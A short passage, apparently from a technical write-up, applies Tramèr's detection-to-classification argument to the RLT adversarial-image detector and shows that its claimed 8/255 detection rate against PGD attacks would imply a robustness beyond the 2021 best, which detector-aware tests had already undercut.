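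The same check works on RLT. The classifier and RLT together handled 88.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 99.3% of images attacked at 8/255 by PGD attackers unaware of the detector. If that held for every attack within the budget, the system would be robust on at least 88% of images, and Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier equally robust at 4/255. The best classifier in 2021 was robust on 79% of images at 4/255. The detector-aware tests had already reduced RLT's figure at 8/255 to between 21% and 23% of the images that the classifier originally got right.
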